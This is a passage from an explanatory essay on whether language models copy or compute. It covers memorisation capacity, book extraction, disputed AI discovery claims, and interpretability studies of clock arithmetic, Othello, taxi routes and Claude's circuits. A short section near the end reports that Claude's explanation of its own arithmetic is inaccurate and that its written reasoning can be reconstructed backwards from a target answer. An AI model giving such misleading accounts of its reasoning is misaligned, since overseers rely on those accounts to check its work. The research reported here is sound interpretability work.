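If a model gives a stranger's phone number a probability of one in two, and the reference model gives it one in a million, the model has memorised about 19 bits of information about that number. If both models can multiply, both will give the digits of $2^{100}$ a high probability, so the measure counts little or no memorisation.

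Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences of tokens to measure how much a model can store. Random sequences contain no grammar or arithmetic to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. As the researchers gave a model more sequences, the amount it stored rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

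At 3.6 bits per weight, the model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits. Spread over its 15 trillion training tokens, that comes to

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.002 \text{ bits per token}$$

Storing ordinary prose takes very roughly 3 bits per token, even with excellent compression. The model therefore has room for only about one token in 1,500 of its training data, even if it stores nothing else.

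The capacity is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the estimate by Morris and colleagues alongside an earlier one of about 2 bits per weight, which came from models trained on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight. The models in these experiments were also much smaller than commercial ones. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even if training used all 16 bits of every weight to store text, the model would have room for about one in 350 of its training tokens.

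Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. The models memorised passages until their capacity was full. With more text, they memorised less about each passage and began to learn patterns that apply to many. On real text the measure probably misses some copying, because the reference model was trained on the same passages and more. If both models have memorised a famous speech, the measure doesn't count it.

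### The whole of Harry Potter

A model could contain a large library of copied prose even if it retained only a tiny share of its training text. If it retained one in every 1,500 of 15 trillion training tokens, it would contain 10 billion tokens of that text, or about 100,000 novels' worth.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models had memorised books. They ran more than 3,000 experiments with 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it could produce almost the entire book word for word.

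Nobody could work out the text of a novel from general knowledge of English. Suppose an imitator of J. K. Rowling had a 90% chance of guessing each next token. The chance of getting 500 tokens in a row right would be $0.9^{500}$, about one in $10^{23}$. Printing a long passage from a novel is therefore proof of copying, although printing the value of $2^{100}$ is not, since a machine could calculate it.

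The book's fame probably explains much of this, since people have quoted and copied it online so often that the training text may contain many passages hundreds of times. A novel that few people read appears once, if at all. A chatbot is likely to reproduce a famous poem when asked for it. If someone asks for a new poem instead, searching the web for its best lines will reveal copying from anything well known.

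Cooper and colleagues wrote partly for the courts, where authors and AI companies make sweeping, opposing claims about how much models copy. Their results suit neither side, and they also count against the views that a chatbot is just a store of human writing or that it stores none. A program that contains a whole Harry Potter book but hardly any of the other books is partly a store of human writing, but not mainly one.

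### Facts and methods

Memorised books are easy to recognise, but identifying which training texts led a model to a correct answer in algebra is harder. One could remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changed, but doing this for millions of documents would take far too long. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues instead used an influence function, a shortcut from calculus that estimates how much more or less probable the answer would have become if a given document had counted for slightly more in training.

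They did this for 5 million documents and two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Some questions were factual, and others needed a little mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended largely on its own set of documents. This mostly fits the fallback claim. For mathematics questions, the influential documents usually didn't contain the answer, or even the intermediate results. The same documents tended to matter for many questions of one type, and they often explained a method, for example by giving the formula for a slope or code that calculates it.

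People wrote the explanations of algebra in the training data, so a model's algebra also depends on human work. But when the model applies the slope formula to two new points, it does the calculation itself, as a pupil does in an exam after learning the formula from a teacher.

The evidence is limited because the five million documents were only a small part of the models' training data, and the rest could have included a page with the exact answer. Influence functions are also approximations, and the problems were easy. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the models had simply stored the answers, because then a page about the slope of one line should not affect the answer for another.

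### Ten problems that were already solved

A model's success on an unsolved problem would be much better evidence against copying, provided that the problem really was unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them on a website.

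Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked the problems as open, which meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved them. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found such papers. Weil deleted his post. He had treated what one well-informed person didn't know as something nobody knew, a mistake much like the one in the argument from incomprehensibility.

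Finding the papers was useful. It also wasn't easy, because an old solution may use different vocabulary or appear in the middle of an article about something else. But anyone who suspected that the solutions were entirely the work of people was right.

Three months later an AI did solve an Erdős problem, as far as anyone could tell. Problem 728 concerns factorials, where $n!$ means $1 \times 2 \times \cdots \times n$. If $a + b = n$, then $a!\,b!$ always divides $n!$ exactly. Erdős and his co-authors asked how far $a + b$ can exceed $n$ in a related formula,

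$$a!\,b! \ \text{ divides } \ n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

without $a$ or $b$ being tiny compared with $n$. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument that the excess can be larger than any fixed multiple of the logarithm of $n$. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned the argument into a Lean proof.

The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. He added that mathematicians knew of no earlier solution, although they had found similar results with similar proofs. His caution was sensible, because when GPT-5.2 Pro proved another problem on the list that month, number 281, people soon noticed that it followed from published theorems. The model's proof took a different route, so it probably wasn't copied from the old one, but the problem was easier than its label suggested.

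By October 2026 OpenAI was publishing results on 372 problems at once. The proof checker Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a similar one appeared in an obscure journal decades ago. It seems unlikely that all those results were in the training text, but nobody has yet searched the literature thoroughly enough to say how many were.

### Who found the enzyme?

A dispute in biology is harder to settle because the human work was unpublished. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* that its Claude model had made a discovery in genetics "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

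About 950 copies of the program, working as separate agents, spent 21 hours on the task. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) explains that they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates and then to 20. One agent noticed an odd arrangement in the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. A second gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats lay beside the gene for the enzyme. The row resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions.

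Biologists already knew of the enzyme, so the claim was about the repeats and the second gene. Nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic released the results without peer review, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same thing. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times. Anthropic denied training on users' transcripts. The agent's literature search couldn't have found Mestre's work, because it was unpublished.

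In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and some of his analyses. He says information about his work may have reached the model in training, or the search may have involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggests. He thinks the second explanation is more plausible, and says he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work.

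The similarity between the findings is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. The DNA was in public databases, so two groups that looked carefully at the same sequences could both notice the same repeats. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that researchers in the field were already able to make such a discovery. A shared mistake, or a detail from Mestre's drafts that nobody could have got from the DNA, would be much stronger evidence.

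Anthropic's researchers have some evidence that Claude made the discovery independently. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They also connect this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence doesn't rule out that Claude had learned from somebody's draft that such repeats were worth reporting, because it would then also have looked at the DNA and written down what it saw.

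Mestre's preferred explanation is easier to support. In comments carried by Scripps News, Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that the paper's lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. They chose the enzyme, and an expert's choice of where to search can be a large part of a discovery. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim to have given only high-level direction, since choosing where to search is a form of high-level direction.

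Even so, if people supplied the direction and the agents did the searching, the agents could have found the answer without people secretly running them and without copying it. There are ways to look for a training leak. Anthropic could search its training data for Mestre's drafts, or rerun the agents' search with a model that finished training before he wrote them. Mestre could give the model the opening of an unpublished paragraph and see whether it continues in his words, as Cooper and colleagues did with novels. A match would be strong evidence of a leak, but he would learn much less from a failure to match, because a model can pick up a fact from a text without being able to recite it.

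## How researchers find a mechanism inside a model

A correct answer doesn't reveal how a model worked it out, so researchers have to look at the weights and activations. The hard part is working out which of these numbers matter and what they stand for.

Researchers have had their clearest successes with models that do one simple job, such as adding hours on a clock or continuing a list of moves in a board game. They chose these jobs because they already knew what a correct method would have to keep track of. The best-known results date from 2022 to 2024, and researchers have since extended some and disputed others.

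### From a guess to a test

Suppose a model reads a list of a shop's deliveries and sales and predicts whether the next customer can buy milk. A natural hypothesis is that the model keeps count of the cartons left.

Researchers can test this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the count from the model's activations. They train it on some lists and test it on others. If it is usually right, the activations contain the count in some form.

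But the model may not use the information the probe finds, even if it is accurate. A car's fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in the tank, yet pushing its needle to "empty" won't stop the engine. The probe may also have calculated the number of cartons itself. If the activations merely preserve the list of deliveries and sales, a powerful probe could learn to subtract the sales from the deliveries. Researchers therefore train a second probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If that probe does just as well, the first probe's success is not evidence that training taught the model to count cartons.

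Researchers then intervene by changing the activations until the probe reads zero cartons instead of twelve, and let the model finish its calculation. If it now predicts that the customer will go home without milk, the count affects its answer. They also try random changes of the same size to check whether any disturbance would have had that effect.

Switching off part of a machine gives weaker evidence than making a specific change to it and getting the new answer researchers predicted. With a part switched off, the machine may simply stop working, as Jonas and Kording found with their games chip. Finally, researchers repeat the test on new cases, preferably ones where a rival explanation predicts a different result.

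### Adding on a clock

A seven-hour shift that starts at 9 o'clock ends at 4. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, which means adding two numbers and subtracting 12 if the total goes past 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer that learned to do this on a clock with 113 hours. They trained the model on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

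The model soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Memorised answers couldn't have helped the model with sums it hadn't seen, so it must have learned a method.

Nanda and colleagues found that the model turns numbers into angles. On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. These add up to 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, the position of 4. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so adding the angles gives 4 without a separate step to subtract 12.

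The model represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the two coordinates of a point on a circle. It combines them using a rule from school trigonometry,

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

and a similar rule for the sine. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score. On the ordinary clock, that score could be $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, where *w* is 30°. For 9 + 7, the answer 4 leaves a difference of 12 hours, a full turn, and scores 1. The answer 5 leaves 330° and scores 0.87, and the answer 10 leaves half a turn and scores −1.

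On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer are only about 3° away and would score 0.998. To separate them more clearly, the model adds up several waves that go round the circle at different speeds:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each wave. The model that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five waves, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had a strength of 1, the right answer would score 5. An answer that is 8 too high would score 0.998 on the wave with *k* = 14, where the right answer scores 1, but its total over all five waves would be only 1.4.

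### Checking that the model really does this

Many methods give correct sums, so the formula alone shows only how the model could be adding. To test whether the model uses the formula, Nanda and colleagues looked for signs of it in the weights, then replaced or removed parts of the calculation.

They began with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeably present in the numbers the model stores for its inputs, and the later parts of the model made significant use of five. Such a tidy pattern is very unlikely to arise by chance. The formula, with just five strengths to adjust, also explained 95% of the variation in the model's scores. There are about 1.4 million of these scores, one for each possible answer to each sum.

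The model has 512 units called neurons, and 433 of them closely followed a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activations with values from a formula made of sines and cosines, the model's average penalty rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change.

They also found that removing any one of the five waves from the scores made the penalty much larger. Removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%, so the rest had been making the model's predictions slightly worse. In another test, they removed ten patterns from the activations, the ones that carry the sines and cosines of the five waves, and the penalty rose to 5.27. A blind guess among 113 answers has a penalty of $\ln 113 \approx 4.73$, so the model did worse than guessing without these patterns.

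The explanation also helps account for grokking. Nanda and colleagues followed the waves during training and found that the model built its new method gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its answers to new sums were still poor. Their training procedure also shrinks the weights a little at each step, and the model's answers to new sums suddenly improved as this removed the memorised answers. Anyone who had judged the model only by its answers at 9,000 passes would have concluded that it could only memorise.

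*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* describes a more extreme case from 2026. The researchers trained simpler networks on sums with so many wrong answers mixed in that the networks got only 0.40% right. An idealised version of the network, using the angles found in the trained weights, got 95.8% right.

### A different way to add

Networks can also learn to add without adding angles directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks similar to Nanda's on a clock with 59 hours. Some learned the method above, which the researchers call the Clock. Others learned the Pizza, which also places the numbers on a circle but takes the point halfway between the two being added.

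On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 7 add up to 4, and the point halfway between them lies in the direction of 8. The same is true of 10 and 6, and of 11 and 5. 1 and 3 also add up to 4, but their halfway point lies towards 2, exactly opposite 8. The halfway points of all pairs that make 4 lie on one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network finds the answer from the line nearest to the halfway point, much as you could tell which slice of a pizza an olive is on from its position.

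This method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, so the two pairs can't be distinguished by that point even though their answers are different. Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

This weakness makes the Pizza easy to test for. The Pizza multiplies the score for the right answer by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which is 0.87 for 9 and 7 but 0 for 1 and 7. The Clock's score doesn't depend on the distance between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues took a network they suspected of using the Pizza and restricted it to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

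The method a network learns depends partly on its design. The Clock has to multiply information about one number by information about the other, which attention makes possible. Networks without ordinary attention tended to learn the Pizza instead.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of one more general procedure, related to a theorem about recovering a number from its remainders. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of waves in a recurrent network, an older design that processes its inputs one at a time, and confirms by intervention that the network depends on these waves.

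It is less clear why training finds waves at all. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), different frequencies compete within each neuron, and the winner depends on how strong each was at the start and how well its parts were aligned. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) still describes the question as not fully answered, and notes that training need not find waves just because they work. Researchers can therefore explain the network's method of addition better than they can explain how it learned that method, even though the network is one of the simplest anyone has studied.

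### Keeping track of an Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so anyone given only a list of moves has to work out what colour each disc is now.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The model received each game as a list of squares, such as "F4", with no rules or picture of the board. On new games, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

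To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers suspected that the model was tracking the board, so they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, while a two-layer probe can find more complicated patterns. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across the network's layers.

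| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Probes on the untrained network are wrong only 25.4% of the time, because random weights preserve some information about which squares the players have used. The drop from 25.4% to 1.7% on the trained network is the good evidence, because the probe couldn't have achieved it without something that training added.

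The linear probes did so badly that Li and colleagues thought the model must store the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the form was simple. They trained a linear probe to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, and it worked. This is a sensible way to store the board, since the rules are the same for both players. The result also shows that a probe can fail because researchers trained it to predict the wrong labels.

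### Changing a disc in the activations

The probes found the board, but the model might still have been choosing moves in some other way. Li and colleagues therefore changed the colour of a single disc in the model's activations. They used the same kind of rule that lowers the penalty in training, but kept the weights fixed and adjusted the activations *x* instead:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

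The penalty *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers wanted, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the step until the probe's reading matched the new board, then let the model continue.

When a row has a black disc, a white disc and then an empty square, Black can use its turn to play on the empty square and trap the white disc. If the white disc turns black, Black has nothing left to trap in that row. A model that uses its board should then stop predicting the move, unless the move also traps a disc in another direction.

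Li and colleagues tried 1,000 such changes and counted as errors each illegal move the model predicted and each legal move it missed. Judged against the changed board, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

They then made 1,000 changes that produced boards no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is especially strong evidence because these positions never occur in a legal game, so the model can't have copied its predictions from one. The simplest explanation is that it works out legal moves from the board represented in its activations.

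The researchers had to repeat the change in several layers, because when they changed only one, later layers still had information about the old board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, compare the activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. Correcting one line on such paper may leave the old figure copied further down.

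The result doesn't seem to depend on one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises what researchers now think Othello-GPT does: it first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves.

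### Karvonen's chess model

Chess is a harder test because it has six kinds of piece and more complicated rules. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small model on real games instead of random ones. He found that he could use linear probes to recover the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, and that editing those activations changed the moves it predicted.

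The model's activations also contained an estimate of the players' skill. This helps with prediction, because a beginner and a master often choose different moves in the same position. When Karvonen started games with random moves, the model played much worse, but it recovered some of its strength when he added the activation pattern associated with strong players. This fits Carlini's suggestion that absurd openings made GPT-3.5 predict the moves of weaker players.

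### A map of Manhattan that looked like nonsense

Researchers often say that a model like Othello-GPT has a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeats the Othello experiments with altered rules, gives a common working definition of the term: an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. For Othello, that state is the board.

A high score for legal moves is poor evidence of a world model if legal moves are easy to find. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns rarely fill up.

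Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it produced between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. Another learned from random routes. Both nearly always chose a legal turn, and probes could usually read the taxi's position from their activations.

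The researchers then tested the models on pairs of different routes that ended at the same junction and had the same destination. The same turns must be possible after both routes, but the model trained on shortest routes treated the two consistently only 10% of the time, and the one trained on random routes only 50%. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

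The shortest-route model also handled detours badly. Replacing 1% of its turns with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The model trained on random walks did much better, still producing valid routes about half the time when three-quarters of its turns were detours.

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the two Othello models treated different move sequences leading to the same board alike. The model trained on random games passed with a score of 98%, while the one trained on championship games scored zero. The championship model had produced legal games on its own, but when the researchers randomly changed one move in ten, only 5% of its games were valid, against 97% for the other model. It may have learned less about other positions because experts' games reach only a small selection of them and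 it had far fewer games to learn from.

### A good map and a lost driver

The odd map of Manhattan was inferred from the taxi model's routes, but wrong turns don't always mean a bad map. A driver with a perfect street atlas can still take them if she misjudges which junction she is at. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the model trained on random walks to see whether its map was wrong or it lost track of its position.

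The researchers found patterns for more than 4,500 junctions and tested them by replacing one with another. Suppose the taxi is one block south of its destination, so the model should choose north. The researchers replace the pattern for that junction with the pattern for one a block to the west, from which the correct move is east. In 200 tests of this kind, the model chose the correct move for the new position 93% of the time. It chose that move 8% of the time when they used patterns for random junctions, and never when they left the original pattern in place. When they gave the model a junction and a direction, its activations most strongly indicated the correct next junction for 77% of the streets.

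The model therefore has a fairly accurate map and uses it. It goes wrong because it stores thousands of junctions in overlapping patterns. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another junction can become stronger, and the model may pick a turn that is legal at that junction but not at the taxi's actual position. This happens mostly on long journeys when the taxi is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in the model's training data.

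If this explanation is right, strengthening the signal for the true position should help. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened it after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of rides with detours that succeeded rose from 63% to 72%. The improvement supports their explanation, though more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed.

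Vafa and colleagues were still right about the model trained on shortest routes. Probes could reliably identify only about 13% of the junctions from its activations, compared with 99.6% for the other model by the same standard. The shortest-routes model produced more impressive routes but had a much worse map, so someone who judged the models by their directions would have been wrong about which had the better map.

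### Predicting orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit, decades before Isaac Newton explained the orbit by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained one on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in systems it hadn't seen.

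They then trained it further, on a small number of correct examples, to report the force on a planet. A model that already used Newton's law should have learned this easily. Instead, the forces it reported followed a nonsensical law, which changed depending on which solar systems the researchers looked at. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had learned rules of thumb that worked only for its original task.

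They reached a similar conclusion about Othello. When models had to learn a new task about the board from a few examples, they tended to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in both, even if the discs differed. This is compatible with the experiments that changed a disc, since a model can store the whole board and still rely on a simpler summary when it learns something new. Beckmann and colleagues found both in the taxi model, which gives junctions with the same legal turns similar patterns but can still distinguish them.

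Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to choices about the data. Vafa's model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, with random starting numbers. The model had to learn from training that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001, and it had only partly learned this by the end. Gravity depends on distance, so a model with a distorted representation of positions can hardly calculate it.

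Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. When the model had a long record of past positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. When it could use only the most recent positions, its activations represented Newton's forces. This makes sense because Newton's law can predict the next position from the last two, while fitting an ellipse takes more points.

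Transformers can therefore learn Newton's method, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that they have. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they hoped to find. Someone using a model to discover an unknown law won't know in advance how much of the past to leave out of its input.

### What carries over to larger models

Othello-GPT is a good test of the claim that predicting tokens can produce only a collection of surface patterns, because it learned only from lists of moves. Li and colleagues designed their experiment with such claims in mind, including Bender and Koller's. The interventions are strong evidence that a program can learn to work out facts that aren't stated in its training text, in this case the colour of each disc. They don't settle Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, because a list of moves contains nothing about why anyone would want to win.

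The clock experiments also show that a machine can really give answers before anyone can explain how. Nanda's network could add before anyone had worked out its method, and the explanation didn't make its answers any more or less genuine.

Chatbots are much harder to study. An Othello board has 64 squares and fixed rules, while the wider world is noisy and has no fixed list of possible states. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model's ability to track such a board doesn't guarantee that it could track the wider world. Nanda and colleagues say that even their small network took a lot of manual work to analyze, and that larger models use many more mechanisms for harder tasks.

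It also helped that the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. They could train a probe to find a disc on F4 because they knew the disc mattered. When someone asks a chatbot how to word a complaint to her landlord, nobody has a complete list of the features the model might track, so researchers need a way to discover them before they can test what the model does with them.

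## What has been found inside large language models, and how much is missing

A chatbot has too many activations for anyone to guess which ones matter, so researchers train a second program to sort them into recognisable pieces. In March 2025 Anthropic used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, adds numbers and finds rhymes. It gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

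### Finding features nobody listed

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, mention a likely reason, called superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Similarly, a pianist can play thousands of chords on 88 keys, and someone who hears only middle C can't tell which chord it belongs to.

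A companion paper explains how the researchers got around this. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a replacement for the model's neurons, with up to 30 million units of its own. Its training penalty has two parts, which in simplified form are

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda S$$

Here $y_\ell$ is the output of the original neurons in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the replacement's copy of it, so the first part grows as the copy gets worse. *S* grows as more units become active, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight *S* gets. In the largest replacement for Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million units were active on a typical token.

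Because so few units are active at once, a unit often stands for something specific, such as Texas or a number ending in 6, which makes it easier to interpret. Researchers call these units sparse features and label each one by reading the passages that activate it. The labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

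### Drawing an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features affected one another, and finally the answer, on one particular prompt. Take the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The strength of the link from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

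where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.5. The contributions add up to the target's total input, so researchers can start from the answer and work backwards to whatever contributed most.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a pruning program discards the features with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand. For the Dallas prompt, they found a chain in which "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". They also found a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step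 route.

The graph describes the replacement, which may not work the way Claude does. The researchers therefore tested it by intervening on Claude itself, much as others changed a disc in Othello-GPT. They turned down the Texas features and turned up the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". If it had only stored the sentence about Dallas, changing the state partway through the calculation should not have produced the capital of California.

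Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active each time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in whichever language the question used. A store of separate English, French and Chinese sentences would not explain this.

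### How Claude adds 36 and 59

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku splits the problem differently. One set of features estimates the size of the answer by combining something near 36 with something near 60, which activates a feature for totals near 92. Meanwhile, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which works like an entry in a memorised addition table, activates a feature for totals that end in 5. Together, these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

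Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths separately. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the estimate of the total barely changed, and Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but Claude answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the first result. The experiments clearly support separate paths for the size and the last digit, but they don't let researchers predict every wrong answer.

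Claude also uses these features in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one passage, it has to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active. When the researchers swapped it for the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Claude may well have seen this citation in training, but the swap wouldn't be expected to change a memorised date in this way.

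### What Claude says about its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, and it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph for the answer it had just given contained the same estimate and last-digit features as before.

The explanation is plausible because Claude learned it from people. Its training text contains many accounts of how to add, so it learned to produce such accounts. It learned to do the sums themselves through small changes to its weights, and nothing in that process required its method to match those accounts. The mismatch can be explained without supposing that Claude knew its real method and hid it.

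The reasoning a model writes out before its answer can mislead in the same way. In another of the studies, Claude started with a target answer. The graph showed it working backwards from that answer to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it, although the written steps appeared to run forwards.

Asking a chatbot how it works, or whether a person is typing its replies, is therefore a poor way to find out. A program can produce a denial or a confession from its training text, and either could be false.

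### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude, which writes one token at a time, to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme.

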